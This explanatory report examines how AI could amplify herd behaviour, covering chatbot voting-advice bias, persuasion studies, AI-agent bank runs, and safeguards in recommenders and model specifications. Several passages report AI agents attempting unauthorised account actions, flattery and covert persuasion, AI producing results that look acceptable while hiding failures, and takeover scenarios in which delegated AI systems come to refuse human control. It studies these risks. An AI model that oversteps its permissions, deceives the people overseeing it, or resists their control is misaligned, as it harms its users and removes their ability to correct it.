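### A lean that nobody chose

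A chatbot can favour some political parties without anyone intending it. In October 2025, eight days before a Dutch national election, the country's data protection authority published a comparison of four well-known chatbots with two online voting guides, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. According to its press release, *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), the same two parties, the far-right PVV and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, came out on top in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one chatbot.

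Chatbots asked for voting advice in the Netherlands sent voters with right-wing preferences to the PVV and those with left-wing preferences to GroenLinks-PvdA, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). Torre News' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning* reports that polls gave the two parties just over a third of the vote between them. The chatbots almost never mentioned some other parties, including the centre-right CDA, even when a user's views matched that party's positions exactly. The Dutch privacy watchdog did not consider this deliberate and attributed it to the way chatbots work, according to TRT World's *AI chatbots 'unreliable and biased' in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*.

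This is a shared signal that pushes people towards two poles instead of one. If a tenth of voters had followed advice with these proportions, the two parties' combined share would have risen from 34% to about 36%. This estimate is rough because the test cases may not have resembled the electorate and the test did not measure whether anyone took the advice. In a survey reported by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI how to vote, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

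The problem extends beyond the Netherlands. In April 2026 the University of Copenhagen (2026) reported that popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when its researchers asked them for voting advice. Developers' rules on political neutrality may not prevent such a bias if nobody has noticed it.

### Why mass persuasion is usually weak

In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon thinks that AI is not close to swinging elections through mass persuasion, and worries more about a gradual loss of trust in institutions. Evidence from earlier campaigns supports his view on persuasion, as Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

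The main obstacle is getting people's attention. If 5% of voters had a persuasive conversation of the kind in the 2025 study, and 40% of its 9.4-point effect remained on election day, average opinion would move by about 0.2 points. The 5% is invented and may be too high, because the participants in these studies were paid and few people would choose to spend ten minutes in an argument about policy.

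Velez and colleagues built a chatbot for people to use for their own purposes and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned some of the voters to a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this for eight weeks, but only when the subject fitted the conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and some of that group had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

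Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, enough to move the same person to about the 64th. On a yes-or-no vote for a monthly payment of $1,500, the quiet persuasion shifted the vote by an estimated 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation shifted it by an estimated 21 points.

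After five weeks, only a third of the target group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to prompt more conversations about the economy. Even then, 40% never saw a mention. Lack of exposure explains only part of the result, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068. A passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. The persuasion was also not entirely covert, since users rated this version as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

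The experiment could overstate the effect, because opinions on basic income should be fairly easy to move and people were paid to use the chatbot often. It could also understate it, because the researchers deliberately kept the chatbot restrained and changed only its instructions, while a determined company could also train it to persuade. The trial also would not measure any effect that spread from users to other people.

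Rival messages are another reason for doubt, since most of these experiments let only one side argue. In an election, opposing campaigns with equally good AI could largely cancel each other out, provided the AI will argue for both sides. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers can decide which positions their models will support, which would give developers power even if every campaign had equal access. An unintended lean like the one in the Dutch test may face no organised opposition. Campaigns that rouse their own supporters also do not cancel out as campaigns competing for undecided voters do, because if both succeed, more people on each side act.

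Limited attention is also less of an obstacle when people raise the subject with the system themselves. Before the main treatment, Velez and colleagues paid their participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present it favourably to some and even-handedly to the rest. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote has also chosen the subject. Such requests are still rare, making up about 0.01% of American conversations with the chatbot Claude in late September 2026, according to figures from its developer, Anthropic, cited by Velez and colleagues. A social media feed can show people material on subjects they haven't asked about, and the feed on X did shift opinions.

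The sceptical case is therefore strong against the idea that a company could quietly reverse a population's views by changing a chatbot's instructions, and it still holds against the swarm scenario. It is weaker against a source that people already consult for the decision in question. Fading persuasion also matters less if a single act is enough. In the donation experiment, AI raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on whether people would give again, but the charity had already received the first donation.

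## Could amplified herding become a catastrophe?

Nobody has seen AI-amplified herding cause a catastrophe, and prices largely recovered within days after the automated market shocks of 2007 and 2010. The case that something far worse could happen therefore rests on scenarios built on assumptions about people, firms and machines.

It is easy to overestimate or underestimate how likely a scenario is. If a story has six steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only a 26% chance, however natural it sounds. The writer Wei Dai, commenting on a well-known scenario in Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), warned that a vivid story can stick in readers' minds and be mistaken for the main danger. But if many different stories lead to the same outcome, that outcome is more likely than any one of them. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales,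 2025) compares constructing scenarios to the way NASA looks for failures plausible enough to guard against, without arguing that a mission will fail.

### A run on banks, markets or supplies

The fastest scenario is a bank run in which AI agents withdraw the deposits. It assumes that many people let agents move their money, that the agents react alike, and that they act before anyone can intervene.

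Financial officials take the possibility seriously. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in a November speech that AI agents could speed up bank runs, and he also worried about traders relying on a few models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). 信報's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026) reports Barr as saying that agents could compress a run into minutes, and that large banks had already caught agents attempting unauthorised actions in customers' accounts. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, had warned that trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison, according to Constantin's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee returned to the subject in November, Business Quarter's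 *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports.

The premise about speed is the best supported. It is less clear whether agents would react alike, because language models followed their own signals in Hansen and Lee's trading experiment. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) tests this more directly by having 15 language-model depositors decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw. The bank pays withdrawals first from cash and then by selling assets at a discount.

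*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) also simulated depositors with language models. 81.3% of uninsured depositors withdrew, and the panic spread to a second bank, which failed after 40% of its depositors left. A well-capitalised regional bank lost only 6% and survived. But 34.5% of insured depositors also withdrew, although insurance should remove the reason to run. Either the simulated depositors were more prone to run than real ones, or insurance would do less to prevent withdrawals by software than economists assume.

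Crosman (2026) reports in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make agents unlikely to empty consumers' accounts any time soon. But agents that automatically move money remove that inertia, so it protects banks only while few people use them.

Agents could also drain banks of the cheap deposits they lend out, without any panic. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argues that agents told to maximise savers' returns would do this, according to IT之家's *AI智能体闯进银行，美国大行开始准备“灾后预案”* (2026). Suppose a bank lends $100 at 6%, funded by $60 of deposits that earn 0.1% and $40 that earn 4%. It keeps $4.34 a year, but would keep only $2 if it had to pay 4% on all its deposits. Savers gain what the bank loses, so this is a collective harm only if the change is sudden enough to make banks fail or cut off lending.

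A run on supplies would be harder to stop than a bank run. If households' AI agents all act on the same shortage forecast and order an extra week's food, demand doubles that week and causes the predicted shortage. A central bank can lend a sound bank all the cash its depositors want, but nobody can produce food or medicine that quickly. Rationing would help, since most of the missing goods would be in people's cupboards.

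In all these cases, the weakest step in the argument is the one from a crisis to a lasting catastrophe. A financial collapse can ruin many lives, but it leaves intact the farms, factories and skills that people need to recover.

### A slow drift towards what is easy to measure

Christiano's scenario is slower and involves no panic. Organisations find it easier to pursue goals they can measure than goals they can't, and AI could make them much better at pursuing the measurable ones without helping as much with the rest. Bales gives the example of a researcher who raises their citation count by publishing papers with errors, which other researchers then cite when they write corrections.

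A little pressure to improve a measured result can be beneficial. Suppose a school divides ten hours between teaching that raises test scores and teaching that tests don't measure, and that the value of the education is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. A school that spends 3 hours on the tests and 7 on the rest produces a value of 21. Pressure to raise scores moves it to 5 and 5, for a value of 25. A much more powerful optimiser moves it to 9 and 1, which raises scores further but reduces the value to 9.

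The scenario therefore depends on how far AI widens the gap between the two kinds of goal. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* identifies this premise and doubts that the scenario is likely enough to worry about, though it does not present its objections as decisive. The premise has some support, because developers train models on ratings and on problems with checkable answers. But AI could also make hard-to-measure things easier to measure.

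Organisations can herd by copying whichever rival has the best numbers, but a common target pushes them all in the same direction even if they never look at one another.

The researcher Carl Shulman, replying to Christiano, argued that a slow drift would be unstable. People who still had fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and to undo things like the manipulation of Facebook users for clicks. If they could no longer do so, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano had suggested earlier in the discussion that AI trained to produce results people approve of could keep producing acceptable-looking results after things had gone wrong, making the problem hard to notice. He still thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The scenario's weakest step is the assumption that AI able to make results look acceptable would exist everywhere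 without any AI able to expose the deception.

### An economy of automated firms

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how firms could serve every customer well and still destroy what people need to live.

1. Companies adopt software that takes over management, and those that refuse fall behind.
2. Automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade with one another until they can operate without anyone else. Critch calls this a "production web".
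3. They sell people plentiful goods at very low prices. This makes it hard to bring a legal case against them, because competition law looks for harm to consumers.
4. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot stop them.
5. The firms gradually use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, which machines can do without.

Critch also describes versions in which engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or in which banks automate to keep up, and these end the same way. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler rejoins them. It hardly matters who is in front.

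Herding could speed up the first step. Managers might automate because their rivals have, assuming the rivals know it pays, and so commit a whole industry before anyone has good evidence. But the argument does not depend on herding. If automation really is cheaper, firms that adopt it for their own reasons will displace the rest. Customers do not need to copy one another either, since each gains from a low price whatever the others buy. Competition and an externality drive the process, so information that would break a cascade would not stop the firms, because a company could lose its market by leaving the process even if its board knew exactly where it was heading.

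One objection is that shareholders also need drinking water, so an AI that faithfully served its firm's owners would spend money to protect the supply. The best reply is that boards might fail to agree to slow down. Each could wish that all the firms would slow down, but still tell its AI to stop pausing for consultation because rivals had done so.

How much this matters depends on how much restraint slows a firm's growth. Suppose a careful firm and a rival start at the same size, and the rival grows by 10% a year. If the careful firm grows by 8%, it still has about a third of their combined business after 40 years. If it grows by 5%, it has about 13%. A small slowdown would leave people decades to agree on rules.

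The last step is the weakest, because as water ran short, its price would rise and governments would have strong reasons to seize control of it. Critch answers that closing down the web would by then mean civil war against the firms and the people who depend on them. That requires governments to have already lost most of their power, which Critch mostly assumes without explaining how it would happen.

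### Institutions that no longer depend on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) offers an explanation for that loss. People influence large institutions openly, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because those institutions need them. A government that needs taxes has to keep its citizens productive, and one that needs soldiers has to worry that they may refuse an order. If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and provides security, people lose the second kind of influence and the first becomes easier to ignore.

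| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Economies and states depend on people | Strong. Pay for labour has been about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% |
| This dependence keeps them responsive | Moderate. States that live on oil revenue tend to be less accountable, but Norway remained a democracy after it found oil |
| AI will replace most human labour and judgement | A forecast, which many economists dispute |
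| Trouble in one institution spreads to others faster than they can correct it | Mixed. Tobacco companies used their wealth to influence both policy and culture, but governments eventually restricted smoking |
| People cannot regain the influence they lose | Very little, because nothing comparable has happened |

An attempt to fix one institution can make another more dangerous. If a government taxed AI companies to give everyone an income, the payments would replace lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people remain well off but lose their influence, and absolute disempowerment when machines outbid people for land and energy and people struggle to meet basic needs.

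This argument involves herding in three places. First, once most conversation and entertainment pass through AI, anyone who doesn't use it loses touch with everyone else, so each person gains by joining. Second, expectations can be self-fulfilling, as in a bank run. If students and employers expect AI to take over an occupation, few people will train for it, and employers will then have to use AI. Third, AI-written culture becomes training data for later models. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed an erratic persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and later models from other companies were easy to prompt into similar behaviour.

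The central argument does not depend on any of this, because workers would lose their bargaining power even if each employer decided to replace them without knowing what other employers had done, and even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

The process could start before AI can do whole jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. Those teams could take over much of the economy and culture if they are more efficient, even if their work reflects people's values less well.

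*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual catastrophe scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That is a large assumption, because AI depends on chip factories, power grids and long supply chains, and a society that was failing to govern itself might also fail to maintain them. An interruption could be terrible, but it might also make people important again.

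### Harms that worsen one another

Each scenario has a step at which people or governments would be expected to intervene. Bales's polycrisis argument covers the case where other problems have already weakened their ability to do so. Bales argues that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, that together these will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and that the total could be an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential.

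An example shows how the second claim could be true. Suppose institutions can repair 10 units of damage a year, and two problems each cause 6. The institutions can fully repair the damage from either problem alone, but when both occur, 2 units a year go unrepaired and accumulate. If one of the problems also cuts the institutions' capacity to 7, the backlog grows by 5 units a year.

Bales suggests four ways in which AI could reduce this capacity. Inequality could cause unrest, repeated emergencies could exhaust public services, wealthy people could insulate themselves from the damage and so see no need to act, and disinformation could prevent agreement on what is wrong. Herding fits best with the last, because people who all rely on one mistaken source may readily agree on the wrong diagnosis.

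Harms can also offset one another. Bales notes that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, but sets such cases aside to study how things could go badly wrong. The argument therefore shows that a polycrisis is possible, but not that the damaging interactions would outweigh the helpful ones.

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes seven ways AI could weaken democratic government even if each answer it gives is harmless. For example, people could send an agency more well-written comments than its staff can read, or officials could rely on decisions that nobody can audit.

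The one closest to herding is belief homogenisation, in which people who consult similar models come to describe problems in the same terms. Rival newspapers can correct a mistake in public, but a chatbot makes its mistakes in private conversations. An earlier draft, *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (2026), connects this to a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, according to which a large group judges well if its members' errors are independent. A standard formula shows how fast the benefit disappears. If *n* people make equally good estimates and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, their average is worth as much as

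*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

independent estimates. With 1,000 people and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about ten.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also argue that AI could reduce citizens' economic, ideological, military and political power at the same time. In the past, people who lost one kind of power could often use another to win it back. But not all the failures they describe have to end in catastrophe, and they note that much of the work on systemic risks concerns harms that are "severe but not necessarily irreversible".

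### What breaks a herd, and what AI does to it

When a herd drives a share price too low, contrarians can profit by buying, and their purchases push the price back up. AI probably strengthens this correction in large markets, because software can find and exploit such errors quickly. But contrarians who have borrowed money may have to sell before the price recovers, as some funds apparently did in 2007. In a bank run, depositors don't profit by leaving their money in the bank. Outside markets, someone who correctly doubts a popular belief may earn nothing for it.

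**Dissenting institutions.** Courts, newspapers, universities and central banks can contradict a crowd and sometimes overrule it. AI could help them investigate faster, but it also strains them. Even without AI, activists sent so many public records requests after the 2020 US election that Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections. A regulator that needs a day to act can also do little about a run that lasts minutes. On balance, AI seems likely to weaken this force, at least until institutions adapt.

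People abandon a course of action when they can see it hurting them. This works much better in a crash than in a slow drift, where the measurements improve as the situation gets worse. In Critch's scenario, cheap goods hide the damage in the same way. AI could detect subtle harm earlier if someone asks it to look beyond the usual targets.

If one AI model misleads its users, a rival may correct them. In Flint and colleagues' experiments, models with almost identical initial preferences settled on opposite words. Freely downloadable models make such variety easier to preserve. But rivals trained on overlapping data may make the same error, and competition among them drives Critch's scenario. Variety also matters between countries. Shulman imagined a future in which AI takes over the United States and China while Japan's AI remains under human control.

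Some evidence, such as a failed harvest or the result of a careful experiment, does not depend on what people believe. It would work against the lock-in that Qiu and colleagues modelled, as long as people gave it enough weight. AI can make such evidence much easier to collect and analyse, but it can also discourage people from gathering their own, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' model of knowledge collapse.

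### When the harm would be irreversible

Most effects of herding are reversible. Prices rebound, banks reopen and fashions change. Some losses are permanent, as when a run on medicine causes deaths, but the survivors can still rebuild. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a much stricter test for permanent disempowerment, which requires that people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it.

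A herd that leaves those means intact is less likely to survive the longer it goes on. If it has a 5% chance of breaking up each year, it has about an 8% chance of lasting 50 years. To cause irreversible harm, a herd would therefore have to destroy something irreplaceable before it breaks up, or disable whatever would have broken it up. It would also have to include nearly everyone, because a country that stayed out could show the others their mistake and help them recover.

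A bank run meets none of these conditions unless it sets off something worse, such as a war. People who believe a false idea, even for decades, can usually still change their minds. A preference shift is harder to classify, because people who have come to like their situation may not want to reverse it, even though they could.

Handing over control to AI is different because it may become impossible to reverse. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI workers. Together these would be much more powerful than humans, and almost all of them might oppose any attempt to reverse the change. Herding could help bring this about if governments gave AI control of their armies, power grids and food supplies mainly because other governments were doing so. Each government might think it could take control back later, and could be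 right until AI systems became able to refuse.

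## Safeguards in the design of models and ranking systems

Developers of feeds and chatbots can interrupt herd behaviour long before anyone puts AI in control of a power grid. They can change what people see before choosing, which data a system learns from, what it optimises for and how much it may influence its users. Researchers have tested most of these remedies only in simulations.

### Keeping judgements independent

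Wrong cascades start because people see the first few choices before enough evidence has built up. A site could therefore hide all choices until, say, eleven people have made theirs, and then show the totals. In the 1992 model, with private signals that are right 70% of the time, this would cut the chance of a wrong cascade from 24.7% to about 7%. The first eleven people would have nobody to copy, but copying would have helped them only a little, so in a population of thousands the benefit to everyone else outweighs their loss.

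Experiments support hiding counts, but they compare always showing counts with never showing them, so they do not test a delay. In the Music Lab, songs' success was more equal and more predictable without download counts. Hashemi and colleagues found the same with language models. When they split the agents that saw no counts into random halves, the two halves gave each song almost the same share of recommendations. Displaying the counts made results differ more between parallel worlds, and sorting the songs by count raised the average divergence from independent taste by a further 65%. A platform that wants to display its counts could probably avoid some herding by not sorting on them.

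In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) suggest that if AI agents trading in a prediction market herd towards early signals, the platform could delay showing the totals or reward agents that bring different information. They do not test either measure.

Hiding counts also throws away information. Someone choosing among 48 songs can sample several, but with millions of videos people need a quick way to avoid the worst, and popularity provides one. When counts are hidden, people depend more on the site's own ranking, which may use the same counts. Van de Rijt's experiments suggest that a milder remedy, keeping the alternatives visible, may matter more than hiding counts, since herds locked in only when popularity decided which options people could see.

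A site could also ask for each person's opinion before showing anyone else's. This preserves a record of what people thought independently, even if they then change their minds. But it protects only against immediate copying. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, the AI's bias appeared even in answers people gave before seeing the AI's answer to the same question. A truly independent sample would need people who had never used the AI for that kind of question, and such people will be harder to find as AI use spreads.

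### Keeping sources apart

When a system treats data it has influenced as new evidence, the direct remedy is to exclude that data or give it less weight. In Qiu and colleagues' lock-in model, this feedback would disappear entirely if the AI could count only what each user had measured for herself, and confidence would then grow no faster than the evidence.

Correcting for a system's influence on the data it learns from is much easier for a feed than for a chatbot. A feed's owner knows what it showed each user and can give less weight to a click on the item at the top of the page. A chatbot learns partly from text on the web, which carries no record of whether its writer consulted an AI first. Its developer could use only text from before chatbots existed, but that text would not cover recent events. A platform could also exempt a random group of users from recommendations and learn from their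 choices, but those users would get a worse service.

Retraining less often is another way to weaken the loop. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, some training mixes improve learning across a wide range of networks only if the AI changes slowly. But such an AI also learns slowly. An AI that keeps 90% of its previous output at each update needs seven updates to absorb half of a change in what people believe, while one that keeps 50% needs only one. The delay matters little for ancient history but could be dangerous after a drug recall, and the model does not include this risk.

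Acemoglu and colleagues find a stronger case for local aggregators, which learn about each topic only from the community with first-hand evidence about it. Newspapers and professional bodies already do something like this, and a specialised AI model could too. Local aggregators help even when they update quickly, because an error about one topic doesn't spread to other topics. People outside the community can still read the output, as long as they rely on it less than the community does.

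With local systems, society gives up breadth and scale. A small community may not produce enough text to train a good model. A general chatbot that passes some questions to specialists might keep most of the benefits of both, but Acemoglu and colleagues leave such hybrids to future research. Their case for local systems is entirely theoretical.

Developers could go as far as having a model learn a separate set of preferences for each user. Qiu and colleagues point out that recommenders already optimise for each person, whereas developers mostly train chatbots to satisfy all their users collectively. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours individual learning but warns that a model with detailed knowledge of someone's values and weaknesses could manipulate that person. The model could also gradually shift the person's wishes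 in a profitable direction and then claim to be serving them.

The first danger may be smaller than it sounds, since tailoring arguments to individuals added less than one point in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The second needs time but no great persuasive skill. Personal settings would also do little to reduce shared errors if every user's version ran on the same underlying model.

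### Limiting how far a system moves its users

Even with cleaner data, a recommender still has an incentive to make its users easier to please. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting how a recommender would change users' preferences before it is released to the public, and penalising those changes.

1. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose. To predict the next choice, the model has to estimate each user's preferences and how they change.
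2. They use the model to simulate how the same users' preferences would develop under a new recommender.
3. They compare the result with two paths that they consider fairly safe. In one, users keep the preferences they started with. In the other, they develop preferences while seeing random recommendations, a rough substitute for having no recommender.
4. They train the new recommender to choose items that users would value under their current preferences and under both of the safe paths.

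The table shows the results for simulated users. A short-sighted recommender considers only the next choice, and a far-sighted one considers later choices too.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
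| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the far-sighted recommender got the most engagement by shifting people's tastes towards content they would originally have considered worthless. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by 30%. The penalty worked almost as well when the researchers trained the recommender on their estimated model of the users, which is all a real company would have.

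The penalised recommenders were trying to maximise the total, so its rise shows that the method works as intended. It does not show whether real people would be better off, because Carroll, Dragan and colleagues invented the users and chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. The penalty also discourages good changes, such as learning to love a difficult composer, if a random feed would not have caused them. In their 2024 comparison of eight objectives, Carroll and colleagues list this approach among those that can still lead to bad influence.

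*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a training objective meant to remove a system's incentive to change people. In its example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path. The agent gets 1 point for taking the long way round and 10 for pushing the person into the river and taking the short path, so ordinary training teaches it to push. Under the new objective, the agent scores each plan as though the person would stay where they were. Pushing then adds nothing to the score, so the agent goes the long way, but it still takes the short path if the person falls in by accident.

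A recommender trained this way is rewarded only for the clicks it would have received if its users' tastes had developed as they would under a default policy. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulated news service built by Krueger and colleagues. Readers' interests changed more slowly, while the recommender lost little accuracy and took less than 15% longer to train.

Readers' interests still changed, even with random recommendations, because the simulation makes readers like whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only for things that are hard to damage by accident. This is a serious weakness in a defence against herding, because a cascade can happen without anyone intending it.

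Making every system optimise only for the short term is simpler, but it can reward clickbait, which attracts clicks and then loses viewers' trust. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored optimising over longer periods partly for this reason.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping how far a person's preferences can shift, both in any one step and in total over time, relative to how they would otherwise have developed. Capping each person's shift would not necessarily stop a population from moving together. For example, the algorithmic feed on X shifted political opinions by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations, which a cap designed to catch large changes in individuals would probably allow. To prevent herding, a developer would also need to limit the average shift across all users and measure it with a comparison group.

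### Changing what the system rewards

Optimising for a different target could make some of these limits unnecessary. Systems could reward considered judgements instead of clicks, as in RLHS, where people rate advice after seeing how it turned out. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes another approach, ranking each user's feed according to a survey of their values. In one experiment, 141 people saw pairs of feeds and had to pick the one that reflected a given value. This tested whether people could recognise the change, a first step towards finding out whether it is good for them.

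Bridging-based ranking changes the target for the whole population. It rewards content that people approve of across a divide, so a large group cannot promote something just by voting for it in large numbers. The best-known example is Community Notes, in which users of X write notes that add context to misleading posts and other users rate them. Meta adopted X's algorithm in 2025. The algorithm predicts how user *u* will rate note *n* as

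*r* = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) explains the terms. μ is how generous raters are overall, and *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater tends to be. The two *f* terms are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when both are on the same side. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for the other terms. X publishes a note if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40 and the note passes some further checks. It labels a note unhelpful if *i*ₙ is −0.08 or below, and any other note needs more ratings.

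Suppose that 80% of raters are in a camp at +1 and 20% are in a camp at −1, that ratings run from 0 to 1, and that mood and generosity together add 0.2 to each rating. On average, the large camp rates note A 0.9 and the small camp rates it 0.1, while both camps rate note B 0.7. A simple average would favour A, by 0.74 to 0.70. The formula gives A a viewpoint of 0.4 and a helpfulness of only 0.3, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1. It gives B a viewpoint of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.5, so only B passes.

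The algorithm also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the effect is the same as starting each note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness, so the score of a note with *k* real ratings is multiplied by *k*/(*k* + 9). B would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40. This makes it harder for a few friends to get a note approved, but it also slows the whole process down.

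Notes seem to work well when X publishes them. Laprevotte cites studies in which notes reduced the resharing of misleading posts by 45–62%. But X publishes only 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post and typically after about 80% of the engagement has happened. If a note halves the sharing that remains, it prevents only about 10% of the total. Meta publishes 6% and has decided that its system is too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to more countries. In simulations, a coordinated 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes.

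Many notes fail only because people stop rating them. Laprevotte examined notes that had passed every other main check but needed more ratings, and found that a third would qualify if further ratings resembled those they already had. Of the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day. He proposes publishing a note once it has stronger support and weaker opposition, in both camps, than several notes that X has already published. Publishing a note this way cannot make the test easier for later notes, because any note that beats it also beats the published notes it was tested against.

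On past data, the rule would have published 75% of the notes that X published, plus almost 36,000 others. Raters judged these additional notes about as helpful as the ones that only X published. The rule would have published the shared notes a median of only 0.9 hours sooner, so most of the benefit would come from publishing more notes.

Outsiders can check the algorithm that X uses to set a note's status, which is unusual for a system of this size. *Request a Note* (2025) ran it independently, and 99.7% of the results matched the status X had given the note. But the algorithm measures opinion crudely. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X places everyone on a single scale to avoid reading too much into limited data. A note might therefore pass because it unites left and right, even if it divides people in some other way, such as by age or country.

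A more basic limit is that agreement across camps is good evidence only if the camps judge independently. If people on both sides ask the same chatbot about a post, its mistakes will look like agreement between the camps. Bridging protects against one camp overwhelming another, but much less against a whole population making the same error.

The largest trial of bridging in feeds found small effects. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or to one of five alternatives, using a browser extension over six months around the 2024 US election. Two alternatives promoted posts that scored well for qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also demoted toxic posts. The other three showed posts that challenged political stereotypes, posts that a language model expected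 both Republicans and Democrats to value, or extra news from reliable sources.

Taken together, the five feeds reduced dislike between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 49th. On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points, which is about two and a half years' worth of its recent growth. People spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences. The feeds had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

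The small loss of time in these results is encouraging, but they are weaker evidence for bridging itself. Only two of the five feeds had a significant effect on their own, the one that also demoted toxic posts and the one that added news. The feed based on approval from both parties, which is closest to Community Notes, did not. It also relied on one language model's prediction of what each side would like, which replaces real agreement with a shared signal.

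Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if platforms adopted such rankings themselves, because writers would adapt to them and people's friends would see them too. That is plausible, but a trial of individuals cannot confirm it.

### Rules for how a chatbot behaves

Developers of chatbots also write down how their models should treat users. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that nudging them could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic also asks Claude to encourage independent thinking and not to flatter, and warns against excessive dependence on AI and against people's views becoming more uniform. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to flatter users or steer them towards an agenda, and rules out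 using the models for large-scale manipulation.

These rules target how a system's output affects people's beliefs, and they have little downside unless they make a model withhold useful information. Getting models to follow them is harder. Carroll and colleagues explain that training can work against such rules because, if people choose between answers after reading them, a model can get its answer chosen by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

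In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because it flattered users too much. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against flattery, but training on many users' approval overrode it. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

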